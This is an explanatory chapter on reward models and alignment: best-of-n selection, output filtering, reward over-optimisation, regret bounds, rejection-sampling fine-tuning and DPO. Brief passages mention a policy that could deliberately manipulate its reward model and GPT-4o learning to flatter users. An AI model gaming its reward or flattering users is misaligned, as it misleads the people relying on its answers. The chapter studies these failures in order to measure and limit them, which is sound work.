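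Scoring the reasoning as it unfolds can help. Cobbe and colleagues compared a verifier that scored only the finished solution with one that gave a new estimate after every token. The token-level verifier had a noisier task and learned more slowly, but it ended up more accurate and was still improving when the other had begun to overfit. Both were trained with labels based only on final answers. To teach a verifier that a particular step is wrong, somebody would have to label individual steps, so an eight-step solution would need eight labels instead of one.

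Majority voting needs no scorer. The policy solves the problem many times, and the software returns the most common final answer. This works when correct solutions reach the same answer and incorrect ones reach many different answers. It fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the policy reaches the right number 30% of the time and a particular wrong number 40% of the time, sampling more solutions makes the vote more likely to return a wrong answer. A good verifier could still find a right solution among those samples. Voting also requires answers that can match, and two paragraphs of medical advice rarely do. Cobbe and colleagues improved results further by combining the two methods, letting the solutions that the verifier ranked highest vote on the answer.

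Developers can test drafts of computer code by running them. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems, as an early example. AlphaCode generated very large numbers of programs, filtered them by how they behaved when run, grouped the rest by behaviour and submitted only a few. Grouping matters when the number of submissions is limited, because two programs that do the same thing are probably both right or both wrong. Automatic tests are much harder to game than learned scores, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought to test.

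None of these alternatives helps much with the question about alcohol. The developer could have a model compare the drafts in pairs, and the survey describes a system that does this as a knockout tournament, which takes n − 1 comparisons for n drafts. The answers don't need numerical scores, but the method still relies on a model to judge what makes a good answer.

### What selection costs, and how many drafts to make

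Best-of-n takes a lot of extra computation for every question, whereas reinforcement learning takes it once, during training. Generating n drafts takes about n times as much computation as generating one, and the reward model also has to score every draft.

The early mathematics result looks less impressive once computation is counted. The computation needed to write a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so one solution from a model 30 times larger would take about as much computation as 30 solutions from the small one. Cobbe and colleagues had the small model write 100 solutions per question, and the verifier required further computation. Selection therefore used more computation per question than a larger model would have, though it spared them from training one.

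Each further gain takes more and more drafts. According to the survey, the share of problems with at least one correct draft grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of drafts, in several fields where answers can be checked. So if going from 10 drafts to 100 solves another 8% of problems, solving 8% more would take about 1,000 drafts. A correct draft is also only useful if the scorer picks it out. With Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter models, results improved up to 400 drafts and then declined, and the team mostly used 100 because that gave most of the benefit.

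Drawing a fixed number of drafts is wasteful, because if the first of 40 is excellent, the other 39 are unnecessary. Suppose a developer could recognise an answer in the policy's top fortieth and drew one draft at a time until such an answer appeared. This would take 40 drafts on average. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the accepted answer would average 1 − 1/80, the middle of the top fortieth. The best of 40 drafts averages 40/41, which is almost twice as far from the top. With a lower threshold, the developer could match that average using 20.5 drafts on average, a saving of 48.75%.

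The trouble is that users have to wait. A server can often write 40 drafts side by side, while one-at-a-time drafting means waiting for each to finish. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, propose a compromise with at most two batches. After the first batch, their method estimates the position u of the best answer so far and works out what N more drafts would be worth:

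expected improvement = N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

If the best answer so far is middling (u = 0.5), ten more drafts should raise the final position by about 0.41. If it is already better than 90% of what the policy writes, the expected gain is only 0.04. The method generates a second batch when the expected improvement outweighs the extra computation and the likely delay. It predicts the delay from how long the first batch took, since a busy server will probably still be busy a few seconds later.

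In simulations with four small language models and three reward models, this method matched best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer drafts when waiting time was not counted. With perfect knowledge of u, the saving would have been 25.0%, so much of the potential saving is lost because the method has to estimate how good the best answer is from a few scores. When waiting time was counted, savings in total cost ranged from nothing to 28%, depending mostly on how much larger batches slowed the server. The gains are modest, and the method has not yet run on a live server. The researchers also disclose that AI tools wrote most of the simulation code and that they did not review all of it line by line.

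The case for stopping early seems stronger where answers are clearly right or wrong. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tests a rule that returns the first answer to which a verifier gives more than a set probability of being correct. On Countdown, a number puzzle, this rule was more accurate with about two answers per problem than majority voting was with any number, even when the vote could also stop early. A verifier can accept the first answer, while a vote has to wait for several to agree. The rule also beat returning the first solution with sufficiently short reasoning, by 6 to 13 percentage points on Countdown, so the verifier was detecting more than short reasoning.

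Developers can also save computation by abandoning weak drafts early. The survey cites one such method, Speculative Rejection, which still tends to keep the high-scoring answers. It suits tasks where a draft's opening is a good guide to its overall quality. It might discard a good answer that opens with a compliment before getting to the point.

### Blocking answers

Best-of-n always returns one of the drafts. If all four say that a drink or two is fine, the user gets the best-written one, which is still wrong. To avoid this, a developer needs a way to reject all of them.

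An output filter uses a classifier, trained on labels such as "harmful" and "harmless", to estimate the probability that an answer is harmful. The developer sets a threshold, and the filter blocks every answer above it. A reward model trained on comparisons is poorly suited to this because its scores aren't comparable between prompts, so no single threshold would work for all of them. When the filter blocks an answer, the software can show a standard refusal, have the policy generate another answer, or pass the case to a person. The policy can also refuse by itself, as a result of its training, before there is any harmful text to block.

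How well a filter works depends heavily on how common bad answers are. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 1% are bad, and the filter catches 95% of the bad ones but wrongly blocks 2% of the good ones. It blocks 95 of the 100 bad answers and 198 of the 9,900 good ones. About 1 in 2,000 of the answers that users see is now bad, down from 1 in 100, but about two thirds of the 293 blocked answers were good.

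The filter is reasonably accurate, but good answers outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on the good ones produces more mistakes than there are bad answers to catch. If 10% of the answers were bad, the same filter would block 950 bad answers and 180 good ones, and 84% of its blocks would be correct. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad answers, 98% would be correct. A developer who looks only at such a test could overestimate how many of the filter's blocks will be correct in ordinary use.

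Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The middle row below shows the filter just described, and the other rows show what it might do at different thresholds.

| Setting | Bad answers blocked | Bad answers let through | Good answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 | 20 | 30 |
| Medium | 95 | 5 | 198 |
| Strict | 99 | 1 | 594 |

Going from lenient to medium blocks 15 more bad answers and 168 more good ones, or about 11 good answers for each bad one. Going from medium to strict blocks 4 more bad answers and 396 more good ones, or 99 for each. The strict setting is only worthwhile if one bad answer does more harm than wrongly blocking 99 good ones. That is plausible for instructions for making a weapon but implausible for a rude remark, which is a reason to set separate thresholds for separate harms, using data labeled by type of harm.

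Generating another draft after a block leaves fewer users without an answer. If the filter's mistakes were independent, a second draft would get through 98% of the time, and only about 4 of the 198 users whose good answers were blocked would end up with nothing. In practice the mistakes probably cluster. If the filter reacts to the word "overdose", it will block one careful warning after another for the same user.

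Filtering usually takes less computation than selection because the policy writes only one answer per prompt, but the classifier has to process all 10,000 answers to find the 100 bad ones. By the same rough rule as before, a classifier a tenth the size of the policy adds around 10% to the computation needed to write them. A filter that scores only complete answers also adds a delay, because it must hold each answer back until it is finished. A filter that updates its estimate after every token, like the better of the two mathematics verifiers, could let the user start reading and cut the answer off if it turns bad.

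More precise labels can help a filter block fewer good answers without missing more bad ones. Suppose many of the 198 wrongly blocked answers were warnings about overdose, because raters had only one label, "dangerous drug content", for both warnings and encouragement. If the developer splits the label in two and has the examples relabeled, the filter might wrongly block 0.5% of good answers instead of 2%. It would then block about 50 good answers along with the 95 bad ones, and roughly two thirds of its blocks would be correct instead of one third. Collecting more examples under the old label would not achieve this, because they would reinforce the classifier's confusion of warnings with encouragement.

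Label noise also distorts measurements of how well a filter works. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are bad, and a perfect filter blocks exactly those 100. If raters label every bad answer correctly but mistakenly mark 1% of the good ones as bad, they add 99 answers to the list of bad ones, for a total of 199. The filter blocked only 100 of these, so it appears to catch about half of all bad answers. A developer who believed this figure might tighten the threshold and start blocking good answers, even though the filter was already catching every bad one.

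The remedy takes fairly little work, because a second rater needs to check only the 199 marked answers. About one of the 99 mistakes will remain if the second rater's errors are as rare as the first's and unrelated to them, but most will remain if both raters follow an instruction to treat anything mentioning overdose as harmful.

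## When stronger selection makes outputs worse, 2022 to 2026

Stiennon et al. and Cobbe et al. had both found that relying too heavily on a learned score made outputs worse. Measuring the effect in detail would have required a very large number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by running the experiment without human judges.

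The OpenAI researchers took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. Then they used a proxy's scores to select answers or train policies, as a developer would with a reward model trained on human choices, and scored the results with the gold model.

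At first the gold score rose along with the proxy score. Under stronger optimisation the gold score levelled off and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is over-optimisation, an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers could previously choose the number of drafts mainly by cost, but Gao and colleagues showed that the number also affects quality.

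### Two formulas for the rise and fall

The researchers found that they could predict the gold score from how far the outputs had moved from the starting policy. They used d, the square root of the KL divergence, as their measure of distance. The gain in gold score over the starting policy is

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α describes how quickly the gold score improves, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. This β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient in reinforcement learning. Both values come from fitting the formula to data, and they differ between the two methods and between reward models.

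If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n gain is d − 0.2d², which peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5. The KL divergence at that point is 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 drafts by the usual formula for best-of-n.

| Drafts (n) | KL in nats | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

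With these numbers, 64 drafts give 92% of the largest possible gain, and 60,000 drafts do hardly better. If the reward model were worse, with β at 0.4, the gain would peak at about 12 drafts, and that peak would be half as high.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it predicted the results well when they then ran the experiment with up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted the data worse.

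Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. The formula for reinforcement learning peaks where log d = α/β − 1, so with α at 1 and β at 0.4 the peak is at about 20 nats, compared with 1.6 for best-of-n. Best-of-n always draws from the starting policy, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last. A developer therefore can't use KL divergence to judge which of two methods has gone further towards over-optimisation. Compared at equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher gold peak.

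Methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

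### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing.

Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. A reward model that guesses has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. Training once on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686 on average, and training on the same 2,000 four times lowered it to 0.684. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655 and gave much better gold scores. These labels contained no random mistakes, because the gold model always chose the answer it scored higher. Human labellers agree 63% to 77% of the time, so a reward model trained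 on their labels presumably needs more comparisons to do noticeably better than guessing.

Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is mildly reassuring about stronger models, but the researchers tested only two sizes, and they warn that their formulas may fail for a policy that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

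The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, and it brought no measurable improvement at a given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on their training settings. They were more hopeful about collecting fresh comparisons during training, as Anthropic had done roughly every week. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.

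The experiment's main weakness is that the gold model isn't a person. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 drafts, an answer about a tornado from 100, one about a bore hole from 3,000, and one about a pothole from 30,000. The gold model scored the pothole answer higher than the sponge. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from its labels, but not any difference between the labels and what people really want, such as the one that appeared when OpenAI's GPT-4o learned to flatter its users.

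### Why the top score goes to the wrong answer

A draft can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overestimates it. With more drafts to choose from, the highest-scoring one is more likely to have been greatly overestimated.

Suppose a draft's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 drafts will then score about 3.5 points above average, but on average only half of that gain will be real quality. Gao and colleagues give a general rule that the real share equals the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error. Errors like these make selection less effective than it looks, but more drafts still help, so a fall in quality must have another cause.

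The main suspected cause is that reward models make larger errors on answers unlike their training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may learn to score length highly. Selection then picks answers much longer than any in the data, at lengths where longer is no longer better.

A rare error can determine which answer is returned to the question about alcohol and medicine. Suppose 20% of the policy's drafts are good and score 1.2, and nearly all the rest are poor and score 0. One draft in 1,000 says that a drink is fine and cites an impressive but fake web address, and the reward model scores it 3. Best-of-n will return this draft whenever it appears among the samples.

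| Drafts (n) | Good answer returned | Fake citation returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 59% | 0.4% |
| 24 | 97% | 2.4% |
| 64 | 94% | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

The best number of drafts here is 24. Beyond that, the policy has almost certainly written a good answer already, and more drafts mainly add chances for the fake citation to appear. This problem would barely show up in an ordinary accuracy test, because only about 0.2% of random pairs of drafts include the fake citation.

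### How many drafts are safe

Finding the best number was easy in this example because every probability was known. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out what can be guaranteed when they aren't. They measured regret, which is how far the average true quality of the returned answers falls short of some better policy that the developer would like to match. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, their bound for best-of-n is

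regret ≤ C/n + ε√n

Here ε is the reward model's typical error on the policy's drafts (the root mean squared error). C, for coverage, is the ratio of an answer's probability under the target to its probability under the policy, averaged over the target's answers. It is low when the policy already writes those answers fairly often. If the target always gives the same answer, C is 1/0.2 = 5 when the policy writes that answer 20% of the time, and 1,000 when the policy writes it 0.1% of the time.

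The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger set of drafts is more likely to contain a good one. The second term grows, because a larger set also gives the reward model more chances to make a serious mistake. Huang and colleagues proved that this growth does occur in the worst case and isn't just the result of a loose bound.

The two terms balance when n is roughly proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3). If the good answer to one question is 200 times as rare as the good answer to another, the first question needs about 34 times as many drafts. If the reward model's error on a question is ten times as large, the best n is less than a quarter as large. But to calculate the best n for a question, the developer would have to know which answers are good and how often the policy writes them (for C), and the true quality of the drafts (for ε). They could estimate an average from questions with known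 answers and use the same n everywhere, but that n would be too large for some questions and too small for others. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to know where the decline begins for a particular prompt.

Even with the ideal n, best-of-n can do worse than the best possible method. Its regret shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's regret shrinks in proportion to ε. For an error of 0.001, those regrets are 0.01 and 0.001, again ignoring constants. Best-of-n does worse because a developer who lowers n to avoid the reward model's mistakes also gives up good answers.

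However, when every answer is either right or wrong, as in a mathematics test, best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes close to the best possible result.

### A kinder verdict, by win rate

Adam Block, who had worked on this analysis, returned to the question a year later with Ved Sriraman in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). They measured success by win rate, the probability that people would prefer the selected answer to a fresh draft from the same policy. By this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method that can only draw drafts and score them, apart from a logarithmic factor.

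The two results don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Success | average true quality of the returned answer | how often it beats a fresh draft |
| Reward model's error | squared distance from the true score, averaged over drafts | share of pairs of drafts ranked wrongly |
| Best-of-n with the right n | sometimes worse than the best possible method | about as good as the best possible method |
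| Best-of-n with a very large n | can get worse | can get worse |

Sriraman and Block argue that their assumptions are closer to practice. Developers train most reward models on comparisons, so it is unclear whether a true numerical score exists. Squared error also changes if a developer multiplies every score by ten, even though best-of-n still returns the same answers.

This is a good argument for qualities such as tone or style. It is less convincing for safety, because win rate, like the comparisons behind it, doesn't measure how bad a losing answer is. The worst cases behind Huang and colleagues' result involve rare answers that greatly change average quality but hardly affect the win rate. When some mistakes are much worse than others, average quality seems the better measure, even if nobody can measure it precisely.

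### Remedies and their costs

One simple remedy, proposed by Sriraman and Block, is to draw many drafts and return one at random from the top-scoring 1/M, instead of always returning the highest-scoring draft. However many drafts the developer draws, no answer becomes more than about M times as likely as it is in a single draft. With M at 50 and a very large number of drafts, this method would return the fake citation 5% of the time and a good answer the other 95%.

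The developer still has to choose M. In the same example, an M of 5 would return a good answer 99.5% of the time, because the top fifth of the drafts is almost all good ones. An M of 2 would return a good answer only 40% of the time, and an M of 1,000 would nearly always return the fake citation. The best setting depends on how common good answers are, which the developer still doesn't know. The method's advantage is that once M is fixed, extra drafts no longer do harm. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain dominant where this advantage isn't needed.

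Soft best-of-n, which picks drafts with probability proportional to e^(r/λ), also limits the damage. Its outputs approach a fixed mixture as n grows, so a rare mistake doesn't take over completely. But the exponential gives extreme scores a lot of weight. With λ at 0.3, the method would end up returning the fake citation 65% of the time. With λ at 1, this would drop to 1.4%, but the method would often pick a poor answer and would return a good one only 45% of the time. No value of λ produces more than about 65% good answers in this example.

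Huang and colleagues' own remedy sets a cutoff, ignores drafts that score below it, and weights the others in proportion to how far they exceed it. These weights are gentler than exponential ones, because a draft twice as far above the cutoff is only twice as likely to be chosen. The method estimates the cutoff from the drafts, then goes through them and accepts each with a probability that depends on its weight. Huang and colleagues call this pessimism because it assumes that a high score on a rare answer may be a mistake. With the right setting, the method achieves the best possible regret, and drawing more drafts can't make it perform worse than its guarantee. It needs more drafts than best-of-n, in proportion to 1/ε instead of 1/ε^(2/3), so an error of 0.001 would need roughly 1,000 drafts where best-of-n would use 100.

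In their experiments, the benefit depended on the reward model. The researchers drew up to 8,192 drafts per problem from a small language model, Phi-3-Mini. On school mathematics, selecting with the weakest reward model made best-of-n 5.6% less accurate than Phi-3-Mini's ordinary answers, while the pessimistic method was 0.9% more accurate. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and the pessimistic method 12.4%. The comparison somewhat favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers used its best setting but did not look for the best n for best-of-n. Many of the differences were also not statistically significant.

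### Penalising unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) lowers the scores of drafts that look unusual, whereas the methods above treat all drafts with the same score alike. It trains a small network on typical answers from the policy to predict the reward model's internal representation of them. The network's predictions tend to be worse for answers unlike those it was trained on, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each draft's score and returns the draft with the highest remaining score.

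They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 drafts. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n, then at 512 drafts.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
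| Varied reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on school mathematics, even though the network needed no new human labels. On the other two sets, which the network had not been trained on, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best. This reflects the quality of the reward model more than that of the penalty. On BigBench-Hard, choosing the highest-scoring of 512 drafts gave a correct answer less than 2% of the time, much worse than picking a draft at random.

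In one problem about laundry, Sarah washes 400 pounds, four times as much as David, and Raymond washes half as much as Sarah. The difference between Raymond and David is 100 pounds, but one long, methodical answer halved David's amount instead of Sarah's and arrived at 50. The reward model ranked this answer at the top of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. According to Yu and colleagues, the penalty was probably so large because the answer didn't follow the required format. If so, the penalty was a response to unusual formatting in an answer that also happened to be wrong. If most of a policy's drafts said that a drink or two was fine, the same penalty could lower the score of the draft that correctly said no.

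The extra computation is modest, about the same order as scoring the drafts. The developer also has to choose the penalty's strength, but a fairly wide range worked well on school mathematics. Making the predicting network more powerful did not help, because it learned to predict the features of unusual answers too, so its errors no longer revealed which answers were unusual.

### Good answers too rare to find

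Selection can't return an answer that the policy never writes, and a flawed reward model can keep it from returning good answers that the policy writes only occasionally. Suppose that a good answer appears once in 10,000 drafts and the fake citation, which scores higher, appears once in 1,000. Best-of-n would then return the good answer at most about 3.5% of the time for any n, because a small set of drafts usually lacks the good answer and a large set usually includes the fake citation. Huang and colleagues proved more generally that for any method of this kind, there are cases in which the regret is at least a quarter of ε√C. With an error of 0.03 and a C of 1,000, that is nearly a quarter of the quality scale.

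Good drafts are rarer when answers are longer. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyzes a simplified case in which each token gets its own score between 0 and 1, the tokens are independent, and the answer's score is their average. In a long answer, good and bad tokens largely cancel out, so nearly all drafts get about the same score. Finding one that beats the average by a margin g takes at least roughly e^(2mg²) drafts, where m is the number of tokens in the answer. For a margin of 0.1, that minimum is about 7 drafts at 100 tokens, 22,000 at 500 and 485 million at 1,000.

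As the paper acknowledges, real text isn't made of independent tokens, and its quality is almost certainly not an average over them. A single early decision, such as whether to tell the user not to drink, can determine the quality of a whole answer, and selecting from a few drafts can be enough to find one that gets it right. The calculation is more relevant to answers that have to get many separate things right.

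Choosing at every step avoids the exponential growth. In the same simplified case, if half of all tokens score 1 and the other half 0, picking the better of two candidates for each token raises the average score from 0.5 to 0.75, whatever the answer's length. A 1,000-token answer then needs 2,000 candidate tokens instead of millions of complete drafts. However, the reward model has to score every candidate, and it has to do so accurately before the answer is complete.

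### Accurate scores that teach slowly

When selection fails because good answers are rare, a developer can train the policy to write them more often. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the reward model that ranks answers most accurately isn't always the best one for reinforcement learning.

Suppose two reward models both use a scale from −1 to 1. The first scores the four draft answers about alcohol at 0.8 for the clear one, 0.3 for the curt one, −0.2 for the evasive one and −0.8 for the wrong one. The second scores them at 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, and gives low scores only to gibberish that the policy never writes. Both rank the four drafts correctly, so both are perfectly accurate on them, and best-of-n would return the clear answer with either one. But reinforcement learning depends on how much better one draft scores than another.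 The second model's scores are nearly equal, so they provide little signal for changing the policy.

Razin and colleagues measured this by the variance of the scores across the answers the policy is likely to write. They showed that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the cube root of the variance. If the policy writes the four drafts equally often, the variance under the second reward model is about 2,800 times smaller, so the minimum training time is about 14 times as long. They also proved, for a simplified kind of policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with a very inaccurate one is faster. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward, because the proxy's scores were more spread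 out.

Accuracy still matters, because widely spread scores speed up learning even when they are wrong, and an inaccurate reward model is more likely to cause over-optimisation. The result applies mainly to how developers choose reward models. Standard benchmarks measure accuracy on a fixed set of answers, often written by other models. A reward model can separate those answers well and still give nearly equal scores to everything a particular policy writes, so developers need to test it on drafts from the policy they intend to train.

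## Training on the kept and the rejected outputs, since 2022

Best-of-n selection leaves the policy unchanged, so the extra drafts have to be generated again for every question. Developers can instead train the policy on the selected answers, so that it learns to write similar ones on the first attempt. They can also train it on the rejected answers.

### Keeping only the best answers

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) selected outputs by checking them against known answers, without a reward model. They showed GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few examples of worked reasoning and had it reason through thousands of other questions. They kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the model on it, and used the improved model to generate reasoning for the next round. To limit overfitting, they started each round of training from the original GPT-J.

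This loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems, because a failed problem yields no training example. The researchers therefore gave the model the correct answer to each failed problem as a hint, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and left the hint out of the training example. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the final model scored 72.5%, while a version trained without hints scored 68.8%. GPT-J scored 60.0% when fine-tuned to answer without reasoning, and a GPT-3 model 30 times larger scored 73.0% when fine-tuned the same way.

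As with the mathematics verifiers, correct answers can come from bad reasoning. CommonsenseQA offers five options, so a guess is right 20% of the time. If a model can work out 40 of 100 answers and guesses the other 60, it will get 52 right, and the reasoning behind 12 of those (23%) will be worthless. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user can drink with her medicine, it would get 70 right, and 43% of the kept reasoning would be worthless. Zelikman and colleagues call filtering out such reasoning an open problem. When they sampled with more randomness to collect more solutions, correct answers from bad reasoning became more common and the trained models got worse.

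According to *EpiCaR* (2026), the method also often harms calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. This may be because every training example ends in a correct answer, so none shows justified doubt.

Most requests to a chatbot have no known answer to check against. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) used a reward model instead. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model wrote up to 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, the reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the LLaMA model on those answers. The average reward rose from 0.77 to 2.29, while it reached 2.08 with reinforcement learning.

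The reward model's scores alone would be weak evidence of better answers, because the same model had chosen the training data. But people also preferred the new model's answers on 100 prompts, by 66 to 14 over those of one model trained by reinforcement learning and by 44 to 32 over those of another, with the rest tied. The method also needs only one model in memory at a time, whereas the usual kind of reinforcement learning needs four.

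Meta used this approach, which it called rejection sampling, for its released chatbots. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the candidate answers, and that Meta trained the smaller models on the best of them. In later versions, Meta added reinforcement learning after this step. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 candidates per prompt for Llama 2's successor. Developers can also sample after reinforcement learning. *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes pipelines in which a model that has finished reinforcement learning generates up to hundreds of thousands of reasoning examples. Developers filter these and mix them with other data, often producing around 800,000 examples for another round of fine-tuning.

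### How several rounds add up

Suppose the policy answers the question about alcohol in the four ways shown below. The developer repeatedly draws four drafts and keeps the one with the highest reward, then fine-tunes the policy on the kept drafts. If the policy learned to imitate the kept drafts exactly, its answers would change as follows.

| Answer | Reward | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
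|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 1.2 | 20% | 59% | 97% |
| Correct but curt | 0 | 30% | 35% | 3% |
| Flattering and evasive | −0.5 | 30% | 6% | under 0.01% |
| Confident and wrong | −2 | 20% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

Two rounds with four drafts each have the same effect as choosing the best of 16. Five rounds have the same effect as choosing the best of 1,024, although the developer generates only 20 drafts per prompt.

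It can also over-optimise with little compute. The fake citation from the earlier example, which the reward model scores too highly, would go from 0.1% of drafts to 0.4% of answers after one round, 6% after three and 64% after five. With ordinary best-of-4, it would stay at 0.4% of answers.

In practice, a fine-tuned model imitates its examples imperfectly, so the shift would be slower. Developers can also replace the reward model between rounds, so they have a chance to correct its mistakes. Meta scored each round with the best reward model it had at the time. The team compared those scores with scores from a more general reward model, saw no sign of over-optimisation, and suggested that the regular updates might be the reason.

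### Learning from pairs without a reward model

Fine-tuning on only the winning answers discards the losing ones, such as the confident, wrong answer, so the policy gets no example of what to avoid. RLHF uses both answers in a comparison, but it needs a separate reward model and then a round of reinforcement learning.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both steps. Their method, DPO, starts from the exact optimum of RLHF, at which each answer's starting probability has been multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled. They turned this relation around. If we know how much more or less likely a policy has made each answer, we can work out the rewards for which that policy would be the best one:

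r = β × log(probability under the policy ÷ probability under the starting model) + constant

The logarithm in this formula is the answer's log-ratio. It is positive if the answer has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. The constant depends on the prompt and would be very expensive to calculate. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels out. The policy's log-ratios can therefore replace the reward model's scores in the loss:

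loss = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of chosen answer − log-ratio of rejected answer))

Before training, both log-ratios are 0, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose a judge chose the clear answer over the wrong one, and β is 0.1. If training makes the clear answer twice as likely (a log-ratio of 0.7) and the wrong one a hundredth as likely (−4.6), the loss falls to 0.46.

DPO needs no new drafts during training, which makes it much simpler to run than reinforcement learning. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well at controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding a dialogue. It works best when the starting model resembles the model that wrote the pairs. When the model that wrote the pairs isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the starting model on the chosen answers to make it more similar.

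### When both answers become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Suppose the clear answer's log-ratio falls to −2 and the wrong answer's falls to −10. The gap is 8, and with β at 0.1 the loss is 0.37, lower than the 0.46 in the previous example. But the clear answer has become about seven times less likely, and the wrong one about 22,000 times less likely. Log-ratios of +2 and −6 would give the same loss.

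If both answers started at 20%, the clear one would now be at 2.7% and the wrong one at almost 0%. The other 37 percentage points would have gone to answers outside the comparison. They might go to the curt "No.", the evasive answer or the fake citation, and the loss would be the same in each case. Lowering both log-ratios therefore changes what users see, whereas shifting all of a reward model's scores by the same amount is harmless.

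The chosen answer can fall because the same parameters produce both answers. "You should not drink with these tablets" and "You should be fine to drink with these tablets" share most of their words, so an update that makes the second less likely can easily make the first less likely too. There is also more room to move down than up. An answer that starts at 20% can become at most five times as likely, which is a log-ratio of 1.6, but its log-ratio can fall without limit. (Long answers start with much lower probabilities, so they have more room to rise.)

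DPO scales each update by the probability that the loss gives to the wrong ordering, so updates shrink as the gap grows. With β at 0.1, this probability is 0.5 at the start, 0.31 at a gap of 8 and less than 0.01 at a gap of 50. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without this weighting. But the weighting only slows the growth of the gap, and doesn't favour raising the chosen answer's probability over lowering the rejected one's.

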